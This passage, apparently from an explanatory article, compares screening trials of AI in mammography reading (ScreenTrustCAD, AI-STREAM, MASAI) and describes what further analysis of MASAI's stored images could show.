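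Other screening trials come closer to making parts of the comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared different ways of reading the same women's mammograms. One radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2 percent fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. But these figures don't cover false alarms, and the human benchmark was again two people. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study where one radiologist reads each mammogram, cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support, which is augmentation. According to the review, these results should not be averaged with MASAI's because the three trials addressed different questions.

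Researchers could still collect some of the data MASAI lacks. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that others could run newer algorithms on them. Running an AI on both groups' mammograms, with a recall threshold fixed in advance, would show how it performs alone, and two years of follow-up would reveal some of the cancers in women whom radiologists had cleared. The comparison would also need decisions from single radiologists who hadn't seen a colleague's reading or the AI's score.
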